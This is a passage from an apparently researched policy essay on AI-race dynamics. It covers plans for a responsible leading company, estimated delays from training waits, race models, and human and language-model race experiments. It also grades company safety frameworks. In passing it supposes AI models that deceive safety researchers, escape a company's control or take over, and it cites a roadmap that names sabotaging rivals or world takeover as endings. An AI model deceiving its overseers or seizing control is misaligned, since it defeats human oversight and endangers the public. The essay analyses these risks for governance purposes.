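| A | Many governments, cooperating closely | 10 years |
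| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside the company | A limited amount of computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none, so the priority is to build political will |

Greenblatt's personal estimate of the risk of an AI takeover is 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. He still recommends that most effort go into Plans C and D, because he considers how likely each situation is as well as how dangerous. Someone can therefore think that a careful company is a poor substitute for an international agreement and still think that helping such a company is the best use of their time.

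Plan C is the one that relies on a responsible leader. According to *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a draft plan for such a company, the leader starts 1 to 12 months ahead and is willing to make major sacrifices for safety, such as slowing down for several months. It first keeps improving its models until they can take over both AI research and safety research. Then it stops making them more capable and uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy. When it has done what it can, it hands the work of building later systems over to the models, keeping some of its lead so that this work isn't rushed either.

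The company waits so long to pause because a month of pausing achieves more when its models are better. If AI made safety research ten times as fast, a six-month pause would produce as much research as five years at the old speed. Researchers could also study the kind of system that worries them instead of a weaker one. Waiting increases the chance of losing control before the pause begins, a risk the company accepts under this plan.

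The result of the multiplication above is probably too high. The company can't trust safety research from models that might be deceiving it, so people have to understand the work before anyone relies on it. According to the roadmap, human understanding is likely to be the bottleneck at this stage, and if it is, faster models would add little.

The company then still has rivals. If it has found a way to align very capable AI that takes little time or money, it can give the method away and the rivals will probably use it. This is the best-shot case from the previous section and the most hopeful ending for Plan C. If the method takes a lot of time or money, companies in a hurry will not use it. The leader or its AI systems would then have to stay ahead of them, persuade governments to restrain them, or sabotage them. Some of these endings look much like a seizure of power. The roadmap lists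 the leading company taking over the world among the ways to stop competitors, so a plan that begins with a responsible company may require the public to trust that company with far more than safety testing.

The roadmap calls misaligned AI takeover "arguably the most likely outcome" of Plan C and predicts that companies will behave much less reasonably than the plan recommends.

### Whether a few months are enough

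Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but no American company has a lead nearly that long, which is part of why he wants the companies to slow down together.

In his September essay, Amodei addressed the older objection that developers who slowed down would not know what to do with the time. He thinks the objection was right in 2023, when models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. Studying their alignment would have been like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Today's models misbehave in interesting ways, so researchers have something to study. That is a good argument that extra months are now useful, but it doesn't show how many are needed.

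Lifland thinks safety research would take many years, and he calls the companies' plans to speed it up with AI nebulous. Others fear that there is little time left to do it. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants development to pause until alignment and security are much better.

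More hopefully, a company may be able to do much more safety work without giving up its lead. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modeled a lab that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. If the lab takes the extra power for safety from customers, capabilities arrive on the same dates, and the lab has done more to prepare for them. In Gan's baseline case, moving this power to safety early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is lower. Even under the best rule Gan tested, also cutting capability research lowers the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

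Those are large gains for a company willing to earn less, but they depend on how quickly safety research reduces the danger, which nobody knows. The lab in the model also has a regulator to limit how much service its customers lose. A company acting alone would have to worry that the customers it turned away would take their money to a less careful rival.

A country may be able to recover from a slowdown even if a single company can't. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China matters more to America than a few months' lead in research. If so, the United States could slow down for a while and catch up later. Anthropic has no such advantage over all its American rivals together, so the argument supports Plan B more than Plan C.

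### The training delay and the waiting period

The six-week training delay and 14-day waiting period that Anthropic voluntarily adopted on November 30 give a rough idea of how much time one company is willing to give up.

The AI Futures Project estimated the effects with a model of how AI speeds up AI research. In the model, better AI systems automate more of the research, which produces still better systems. Progress also depends on computing power and on "research taste", the skill of choosing worthwhile experiments. The modelers are unsure of many of the inputs, so they run the model with many values and report the middle result.

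Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* how they revised their forecasts in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the speed-up was due to AI. They kept only the model runs that matched this estimate. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. They define such a researcher as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

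Lifland reports that Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic delayed the training run but didn't stop its research. Its staff and existing models can keep running experiments and improving their methods, and the next run will benefit from what they learn.

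The 14-day waiting period has a larger effect if Anthropic keeps to it throughout the period of rapid progress. Lifland estimates that it would delay the superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. With the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, the delays would be about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. This generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

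Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and got longer delays. They found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126.

| Waiting period | Superhuman AI researcher (Lifland) | AI for nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
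| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months* | About 3.5 to 5 months* | 126 days |

*Lifland's estimates are for a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The estimates differ mainly because they measure the delay to different milestones. A company that must wait before using its newest model keeps using the previous one, which is slightly worse, so it falls a little behind where it would have been. Each model then contributes less to the next than it would have without the wait, so the delay grows and is larger for later milestones.

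A much simpler equation shows the same pattern. Let *C* be the amount of research that a company's best AI can do, and suppose that *C* grows in proportion to the research done by the model the company is allowed to use, which is *L* days old:

C′(t) = g · C(t − L).

Without a wait, *C* grows at the rate *g*. With one, growth settles at a lower rate *λ*, which satisfies

λ = g · e^(−λL).

Suppose *g* is 2 per year. Then *C* takes about 420 days to grow tenfold with no wait, 451 days with a 14-day wait and 542 days with a 60-day wait, so the waits cause delays of 31 and 122 days. Each time *C* grows by a factor of about 2.7, the company loses a little less than one waiting period, so the delay to a hundredfold improvement would be twice as long. Each day of waiting adds slightly less delay when the wait is longer, because slower progress leaves an old model less far behind the newest one.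 In Gould and Bostock's results too, the 60-day wait is more than four times as long as the 14-day wait but causes only 3.4 times the delay.

These numbers match theirs partly by luck, since I chose the growth rate and the tenfold target for illustration. But the equation suggests that the delay is easier to predict than the date. If *g* were 1 instead of 2, tenfold growth would take twice as long without a wait, yet a 60-day wait would still delay it by about 129 days.

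This is reassuring, because the dates are very uncertain. Before METR's report, progress as fast as METR found had less than a 4% chance under even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant in which AI improves more slowly at judging whether an experimental gain will be valuable in real use. That one change moved the projected arrival of AI that can outperform top experts from June 2027 to February 2029.

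Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, made a quicker estimate. He assumed that six more generations of Claude would be enough for AI to escape Anthropic's control, and that all progress would stop during a 14-day wait for each generation, for a total of 84 days. He meant this estimate to be generous. It is more than twice Gould and Bostock's 37 days, largely because research continues with the older system in their model.

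Stronger measures could gain more time. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that limiting capability research to 15% of a company's computing power from January 2027 would delay the fastest phase of AI progress by a year. They think this would probably still not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that year to set up something more durable. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, would ideally combine such a cap with a waiting period, because the cap slows research immediately and the wait helps later.

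### What the estimates leave out

If only one company waits, the world may gain less time than these figures suggest. Suppose Anthropic is three weeks ahead of the next company and its waiting period delays it by four weeks. The next company will then reach the milestone first, only three weeks later than Anthropic would have without the wait. One company's voluntary wait can't delay the whole field by more than that company's lead unless its rivals slow down too. They might slow down because they have less to copy or feel less pressure, but they might also see a chance to overtake.

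The wait is also meant to give people time to test a model before it helps build its successor. A company that found a serious fault during the wait might prevent far more harm than the delay itself does. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests starting with a 10-day wait and possibly extending it to 90 days, because some problems, such as those that appear only when many agents work together, take longer to find.

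Companies test and use unfinished versions of a model during training, so a promise to delay internal use has to specify when the delay starts. In annawang's post, it starts when the company gives an auditor a digital fingerprint of the exact model it wants to use. Anthropic's promise applies "after training" to models that advance the frontier, and a company in a hurry could interpret both conditions narrowly. Outsiders also could not easily tell whether the company had kept its promise. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that checking a delay on internal use requires verified information about how a company uses its computing power.

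The most valuable effect may be on the law. Amodei presents Anthropic's steps as a demonstration of the principles he wants Congress to adopt, and Lifland, who finds them too weak, thinks it is good to practice the technique. By Lifland's figures, a legally required wait of at least 60 days would delay the superhuman AI researcher about four times as long as Anthropic's 14 days would. If the experiment raised the chance of such a law by 25 percentage points, the expected delay from the law would about equal the direct delay. The increased chance of a law would probably be worth more, because the law would also bind Anthropic's rivals. I don't know whether 25 points is realistic. The experiment could also backfire if legislators came to regard 14 days as the responsible standard and required no more.

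### Whether a careful company should simply stop

Häggström mainly objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait until its competitors have to do the same. He thinks a company on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay that. He sides with those who want the leading companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness of the danger.

Amodei thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

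Much of this disagreement is about how dangerous Anthropic's own work is. The argument against stopping alone assumes that a careful developer will probably get things right. If Anthropic's AI and the AI that would replace it are both very likely to cause a catastrophe, Anthropic's greater care makes little difference, and even a short delay is better than none. The choice also depends on how others would respond. A leading company that gave up its position would be making a sacrifice, so governments might take its warning more seriously than an essay.

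The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* is about how a company could use its lead, but it also describes the option of giving that lead up. The company would stop improving its models, let others overtake it, put all its resources into safety, and give the results to whoever was in front. The obvious objection is that the new leader might not use the results properly. The roadmap says this is a serious concern, but also a convenient one for a company to believe. It says it is quite plausible that people will look back and think stopping was obviously right, and quite unlikely that any chief executive will do it.

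## Motives and competition

Relying on a careful leading company makes sense only if that company wants a good outcome and keeps wanting one when pursuing it becomes expensive. Outsiders can't verify this, so anyone who writes rules for AI developers has to decide what to assume about their motives. The right assumption depends partly on how much motives affect conduct when companies are racing one another.

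### Designing for the worst case

In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), the Scottish philosopher David Hume endorsed the maxim that whoever designs a government should assume every man is "a knave" who cares only about private interest. The designer then divides power so that even selfish officials serve the public. Hume thought that without such a design, people have only their rulers' good will to protect them, which he considered no security at all.

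Hume did not believe that most people were knaves, and he found it odd that a maxim could be "true in politics" and "false in fact". He thought this was because people behave worse in groups. Someone who would be ashamed to do wrong alone can count on colleagues to approve of whatever helps the group, and soon learns to ignore outside critics. Groups also decide by majority, so a few public-spirited members change nothing if most members follow the group's interest. An AI company could likewise employ mostly conscientious people and still cut a safety test short.

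In *The Federalist 51* (1788), James Madison defended the proposed US Constitution. He wanted officials in each branch of government to have both the power and a personal motive to resist the other branches. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. He also wanted each branch to have as little say as possible in appointing and paying the members of the others. An auditor whom an AI developer chooses and pays would lack that independence.

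Competition between AI companies does not automatically provide the kind of check that Madison wanted between branches of government. Those branches could block one another, but Google can't veto a training run at OpenAI. If Google is worried about what OpenAI is building, its easiest response is to build something similar sooner.

Frey, Stutzer and Benz (2001) distinguish two common arguments for strict constitutions. One is that people act like knaves unless something constrains them. The other is that, although the average person may be decent, harm rises disproportionately as behavior gets worse, so the law has to be strict enough for the worst case. The second argument fits AI better, because a single very careless developer could do irreversible damage.

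The case for designing rules for the worst-case developer is much weaker if strict rules make good developers behave worse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that strict rules raise a selfish developer's chance of avoiding catastrophe from 0.5 to 0.9 but lower a sincere developer's from 0.95 to 0.93 by wasting its staff's time. The rules are then worth having if there is more than about a 5% chance that the developer is selfish. If they lowered the sincere developer's chance to 0.85, the threshold would be 20%.

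### How rules can drive out good will

Economists use the term *crowding out* for cases where a reward or penalty weakens the moral reasons people already had for behaving well. Frey (1997), in *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues*, argued that strict rules have this effect. Laws that express distrust can damage people's attitude to the state, so Frey wanted a constitution that is strict enough to deter exploitation but still conveys trust.

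The best-known example comes from Haifa, where six day-care centers began to fine parents who picked up their children late. Parents were then late twice as often, and they did not improve when the centers dropped the fine after 12 weeks. In *Policies Designed for Self-Interested Citizens May Undermine "The Moral Sentiments"*, Bowles (2008) suggests that the fine led parents to think of lateness as something they could buy.

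Bowles also describes an experiment by Cardenas and colleagues that is closer to the AI problem, because each participant could profit by damaging something the whole group shared. In the experiment, rural Colombians who depended on local forests each chose privately how many months to spend exploiting a shared forest. The group would do best if each person spent about six and a half months less than the most profitable choice for that individual. Over eight rounds without discussion or penalties, people held back by roughly half that much.

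The researchers then changed the rules. Some groups could talk face to face but could not make binding promises, and their members held back by an average of four months or more. Other groups could not talk but faced monitoring and fines for taking too much. These groups came close to their best collective result at first, but began to move away from it after two rounds. In the last three rounds they behaved almost as selfishly as the fines allowed, and gave up only a fifth as much income to protect the forest as the groups that talked.

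These figures measure good will rather than damage to the forest, since the fine also reduced how much a selfish person would want to take. The fine was too small to make full compliance profitable, and a larger one might have protected the forest even if no good will remained.

Incentives often crowd out ethical motives, but not always. They did so in most of the 41 experiments Bowles reviewed, and in a few they strengthened those motives. A broader survey by Frey also found evidence of both effects. In a laboratory study by Bohnet and Frey, people kept their contracts when enforcement was weak or strong, but not when it was in between. If the same is true of AI companies, an underfunded regulator that catches some violations could be worse than either a strong regulator or none.

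Companies already care about money, so they may have less good will to lose than the parents in Haifa. The greater danger is that their employees stop taking the initiative. No rule can list every warning sign, so safety depends partly on people who report things that nobody told them to look for. If a company starts treating safety as passing inspections, its staff may report less, though this is a conjecture because the experiments tested individuals rather than companies.

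Strict rules can also protect good will. Bowles points out that people are less likely to copy those who are public-spirited when selfish people can exploit them. A careful AI company that keeps losing customers to careless rivals may eventually give up its precautions, and a rule that binds those rivals would help the company keep its precautions in place.

In *Motivation, Agency, and Public Policy* (2003), the British economist Julian Le Grand called public-spirited people "knights" and selfish people "knaves", and argued that policies should give both reasons to do the same thing. For instance, a government could buy AI only from developers that pass an outside safety test. A selfish developer would want the contract, and a public-spirited one would earn money for precautions it wanted to take anyway.

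### Starting with trust

The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a middle course in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). The regulator first assumes that a company will cooperate, and relies on advice and persuasion. If the company abuses this trust, the regulator escalates to a warning, then to civil and criminal penalties, and finally to suspending or revoking the company's license. When the company starts to comply, the regulator becomes gentler again. The severe penalties are rarely necessary, but they give companies a reason to listen to the advice.

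This approach mostly avoids crowding out, because a sincere company may never face a penalty. It works best when violations are frequent, visible and small. A regulator can learn a lot about a mining company from minor breaches before anybody dies, but an AI developer's first serious breach might be a catastrophe, leaving no chance to escalate penalties. The final penalty also has to be believable, and a government that depends on a company's models for defense might hesitate to shut the company down.

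A regulator could address part of this problem by basing its initial strictness on how dangerous an activity is. If a developer filed a report late, the regulator would begin with advice. But every developer, whatever its reputation, would need permission before an irreversible step such as publishing the weights of a model that could help people make pathogens. Applying the requirement to everyone would also show less distrust of any particular company.

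### A race between careful teams

Competition may push companies with quite different motives toward similar conduct. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how this can happen, using a simple mathematical model of a race to build the first very powerful AI.

There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever safety levels the losers chose.

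Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number *μ* measures how much capability matters compared with skimping on safety, so a team gains little by skimping when *μ* is large.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all choose the same safety level, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But if it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/*n*, it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*. The team stops cutting corners when the gain and the loss are equal:

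se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en).

If this formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, doubling the number of teams halves the winner's safety level.

When each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), capped at 1, so weaker teams take more risks. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team wins and chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, also capped at 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. A team with a narrow lead therefore takes few precautions, which is worrying when real leads last only a few months.

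The table gives the chance of disaster from these formulas when *μ* = 2.

| What teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about capabilities | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams and more information generally make disaster more likely here. But if teams know only their own capability and *μ* is high, adding teams can reduce the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that cut corners. With *μ* = 6 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five. When *μ* and *e* are both low, publishing every team's capability can be safer than letting each team know only its own.

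These teams all consider disaster the worst possible outcome, or tied for the worst, and they take risks because the others might win. Motive matters in the model through enmity, *e*. If *e* is zero and capabilities are either public or unknown to everyone, every team chooses complete safety, however many rivals it has. If teams know only their own capability, weak teams still take some risk, but the chance of disaster is lower than with any enmity. With *e* at zero and *μ* = 2, that chance is about 8% for two teams and 0.5% for five.

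Enmity can come from sincere concern as well as greed. A developer that believes its rivals are reckless, or that an authoritarian government will control their AI, may see their success as nearly as bad as a disaster. In the model, it would cut as many corners as a company that simply hated losing. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to companies that promise to give away part of any enormous profits, which would leave them less to compete for.

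The result about information concerns what teams know about each other's capabilities, so it does not count against transparency in general. A company has a reason to hurry if it learns that a rival is close behind, but it may feel able to test carefully if it learns that the rival is doing so. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements. Disclosure rules could therefore focus on precautions first, although any agreement about pace would also require information about capabilities.

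### How much of the danger comes from the race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to estimate how much competition adds to the danger. His model has three labs and covers the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing labs get through this period in 18 months and have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. If one rule limited all three labs' research to the level that was best for them jointly, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1%.

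The labs in the model go too fast for two reasons. Each wants the commercial prize for arriving first. Each also ignores most of the danger it creates, because a catastrophe would destroy its rivals' business as well as its own. The contest for the prize accounts for 65% of the difference in risk by Gan's preferred average, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

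These percentages depend heavily on assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project. He assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then made the contest intense enough to explain that choice. So the model is not independent evidence that the contest is strong.

The model is more useful for comparing policies. When one lab slows to the coordinated level, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit of a common rule. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety but could still race, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall from 75% to 53.6%. Better safety work helps in this model, but much of the danger remains unless something also limits speed.

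### People playing the race

A second family of models represents the race as a series of rounds. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers repeatedly choose between safe development, which is slower and costs more, and unsafe development, which may cause them a setback. The risk of a setback grows the more often they choose unsafe development.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned this idea into a game played by people. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished. Each participant played a company competing with one other company. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved a player forward one and a half steps.

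If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 unit of money that round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Only winners and tied players risked a setback, in which they would lose everything they had earned in the race. The risk equaled the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the pair's maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90%. The table shows what a player could expect to earn if both players made the same choice in every round.

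| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

At a maximum risk of 10%, Unsafe has the higher payoff whatever the rival does. At 60% or 90%, Safe is the better reply to a rival who always plays Safe, but Unsafe is still the better reply to one who always plays Unsafe. Two players who trusted each other could each expect 59 units, while two who did not might end up with 27 or 7.

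People chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the group with a maximum risk of 10%, and 56% of the time in the groups with a maximum risk of 60% or 90%. These figures exclude the first round. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. They had also predicted that a person's willingness to gamble, which they measured separately, would affect Unsafe play, but found no significant effect.

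The best predictor of a player's choice was the opponent's previous move. In one version of the analysis, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. This result barely reached statistical significance in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and missed it in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point slightly the other way. The researchers had not planned these tests in advance, so another experiment would need to confirm the pattern.

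Winners also chose Unsafe more often than losers. This is consistent with the finding about lagging players, because Unsafe moves a player forward faster. But cause and effect are hard to separate, since a player's position partly reflects earlier choices.

### Language models playing the race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) had seven language models play the same game and compared them with the human participants over the first five rounds. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano chose it least often (17%), followed by Claude Sonnet 5 (22%), Claude Opus 5 (33%) and GPT-5.4-nano (54%). The three Gemini models chose it between 73% and 83% of the time.

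People also varied more than any single model. The researchers sorted the sequences of moves into 11 common patterns, and all 11 appeared among the humans. Every Claude Opus 5 player followed one of two patterns. GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human average, but 52% of its players fitted none of the patterns.

The opponent's previous move best predicted the next choice for humans and Claude Sonnet 5, while the player's position in the race best predicted it for GPT-5-nano. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, it instead chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). The researchers suspect this happened because players who often chose Unsafe moved into the lead.

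Changing the description from the most cautious executive to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured willingness to gamble had almost no relation to Unsafe play. The two measures aren't equivalent, however, because the models were following an instruction and the people were not.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested a small model from another family, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time. It correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time, and expected earnings only 17%. They did not report the same test for the seven models in the main comparison, so some of those may have been reacting more to the wording of the prompt than to the incentives.

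### What the games can show about companies

The human experiment shows that a race can lead ordinary people with no shareholders and no history of rivalry to make many unsafe choices. They mostly chose Unsafe even when two players who always chose Safe would have earned far more. So unsafe conduct at an AI company is weak evidence that the people who run it are unusually greedy or reckless.

The games also show that a player's position in the race does not fully determine its behavior. Different models behaved very differently under identical rules, and so did different people. Neither experiment supports the claim that changing a developer's leadership would make no difference.

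Neither experiment measures how strong these effects are at Anthropic or Meta. The players risked a few pounds and could not talk to each other, whereas companies have regulators, reputations and years to negotiate. In the game, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. An AI disaster would also hurt rivals and the public, so companies have even less reason than the players to take the full danger into account.

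People respond to what their rivals do, and this is probably the most transferable finding. The effect was strong in the human data, and the payoffs explain why it makes sense. It suggests that one company's visible carelessness can lead others to be careless, and that credible evidence of a rival's restraint could help a company hold back.

### What people inside the companies report

Employees can report on competitive pressure directly. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 employees' statement, cites it. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, who have more influence over the pace of AI than almost anyone. In a personal comment, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

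This testimony is valuable because it comes from people at rival companies with different reputations for caution. But the signatories chose to sign, so they may not be typical of their colleagues. Executives also have a motive to blame competition for their own decisions. The statement is more credible because the signatories ask for tools that could be used to restrain their own employers.

The training delays at OpenAI and Anthropic, which no binding agreement required, suggest that the pressure still leaves companies some room for choice.

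John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave another reason for signing. He wanted to make it common knowledge that companies may need ways to coordinate, and he hoped they would start designing these before the government got involved. This fits the game at higher risk levels, where a player who prefers mutual safety still needs some assurance that the other will play safely.

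Outside experts also worry about competition. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey in which 272 specialists rated 24 risks. Competitive dynamics tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest expected severity. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from competition within five years at 16.6% if companies and governments carried on as usual, and below 10% with practical countermeasures. Their definition of catastrophe included financial losses above $100 billion, so these are not estimates of an AI takeover.

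### Rules for developers whose motives are unknown

Each assumption about developers suggests a different kind of rule, and each can go wrong.

| Assumption about developers | What it suggests | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere | Give them discretion and help them coordinate | A selfish developer exploits the freedom |
| Selfish | Make unsafe conduct unprofitable and inspect from outside | Careful staff do only what inspectors check |
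| Mixed | Start with trust and escalate after abuse | The first abuse may be catastrophic |
| Changing over time | Set firm duties before pressure rises | The duties may become outdated |

A regulator that grants a company special freedom because of its good record assumes that the company will stay the same. But a company can change its leaders, run short of money or fall behind, and AI companies have already weakened some of their earlier promises. Hume noticed a similar problem with kings. Because one person holds the crown, the same powers may be too great under one king and too small under the next, so no fixed check suits them all.

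Limiting the most dangerous steps for every developer works under all four assumptions. A selfish developer has to obey the limits if enforcement is strong enough. A sincere one can take precautions without losing the race, and the limits still apply if its leaders become less scrupulous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a minimum safety level that every team had to meet would remove the advantage of going below it. Applying the same rule to only one team would mostly help its rivals.

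Letting outsiders see evidence of a company's conduct is similarly useful. It can expose a selfish developer, help a sincere one convince its rivals that it is being careful, and reveal when a company starts to change. Protecting employees who report problems helps for the reason Hume gave: a company may behave worse than most of its members would alone.

Reducing the reward for coming first would also help, as long as companies can't back out once they are winning. A promise to share profits would weaken a greedy company's reason to race. It would have less effect on a company racing because it fears what a rival would do with powerful AI. Assurance that nobody can use AI to seize power might matter more to that company.

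Small fines work poorly under most of these assumptions. A selfish company can treat them as a cost of doing business, and a sincere company's staff may come to think the same way. Special treatment for trusted developers is risky because it works only while the trust is justified.

Even a common limit may be too high if regulators and companies all underestimate how dangerous a new model is. Every developer could then obey it in good faith and still cause a catastrophe.

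## Voluntary promises and checks inside companies

A company can try to restrict its own future behavior by publishing a promise to stop under certain conditions and letting a board or a trust enforce that promise against its managers. If this works, safety depends less on who runs the company. But people who make a voluntary promise can usually change it, so the most useful thing to know about any internal check is who can overrule it.

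### What safety frameworks promise

By late 2025, twelve developers had published safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded all twelve for the nonprofit SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Six other companies, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu (now Z.AI), had promised a framework but not published one. DeepSeek and Alibaba had never promised one.

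The graders adapted 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it didn't address it, 50% if it gave decent detail but had important gaps, and 100% if the commitment was exemplary. A company that wrote "we may consider" got less credit than one that wrote "we will". Two other researchers checked the initial scores for consistency. The table shows the results for five frontier developers.

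| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analyzing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best commitments combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

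The lowest overall score was 8%, for the Canadian company Cohere. The last row describes an imaginary company that copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion. It would score three times the median.

The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since nuclear operators have had decades to develop their methods. The scores also measure documents rather than conduct, so a careful company that publishes little will do badly, while a careless one can do well by making promises it won't keep. xAI, for instance, released its Grok 4 model without the report on test results that its framework had led people to expect. The graders also disclosed that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third, which could have biased the scoring.

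The biggest weakness for outsiders is that they often can't tell what would break a promise. No company stated its limit in terms of both the severity and the likelihood of harm. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it did not say how likely such harm would have to be for it to stop. On promises to halt development when safeguards fall short, the best score was 50%. OpenAI committed to "halt further development" at its highest danger level, whereas xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system. Commitments on loss of control were weaker still, with a median score of 6% for ways of showing that a misaligned model would remain safe.

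The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, grades companies on a wider range of evidence in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI did best, with a C+ each. No company got better than a D for its plans to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence that 16 companies were keeping their promises to the Biden administration. The average score was a little over half, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting their model weights. Some of them may have had decent but undisclosed security, which outsiders could not have known about.

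### Who makes the decision

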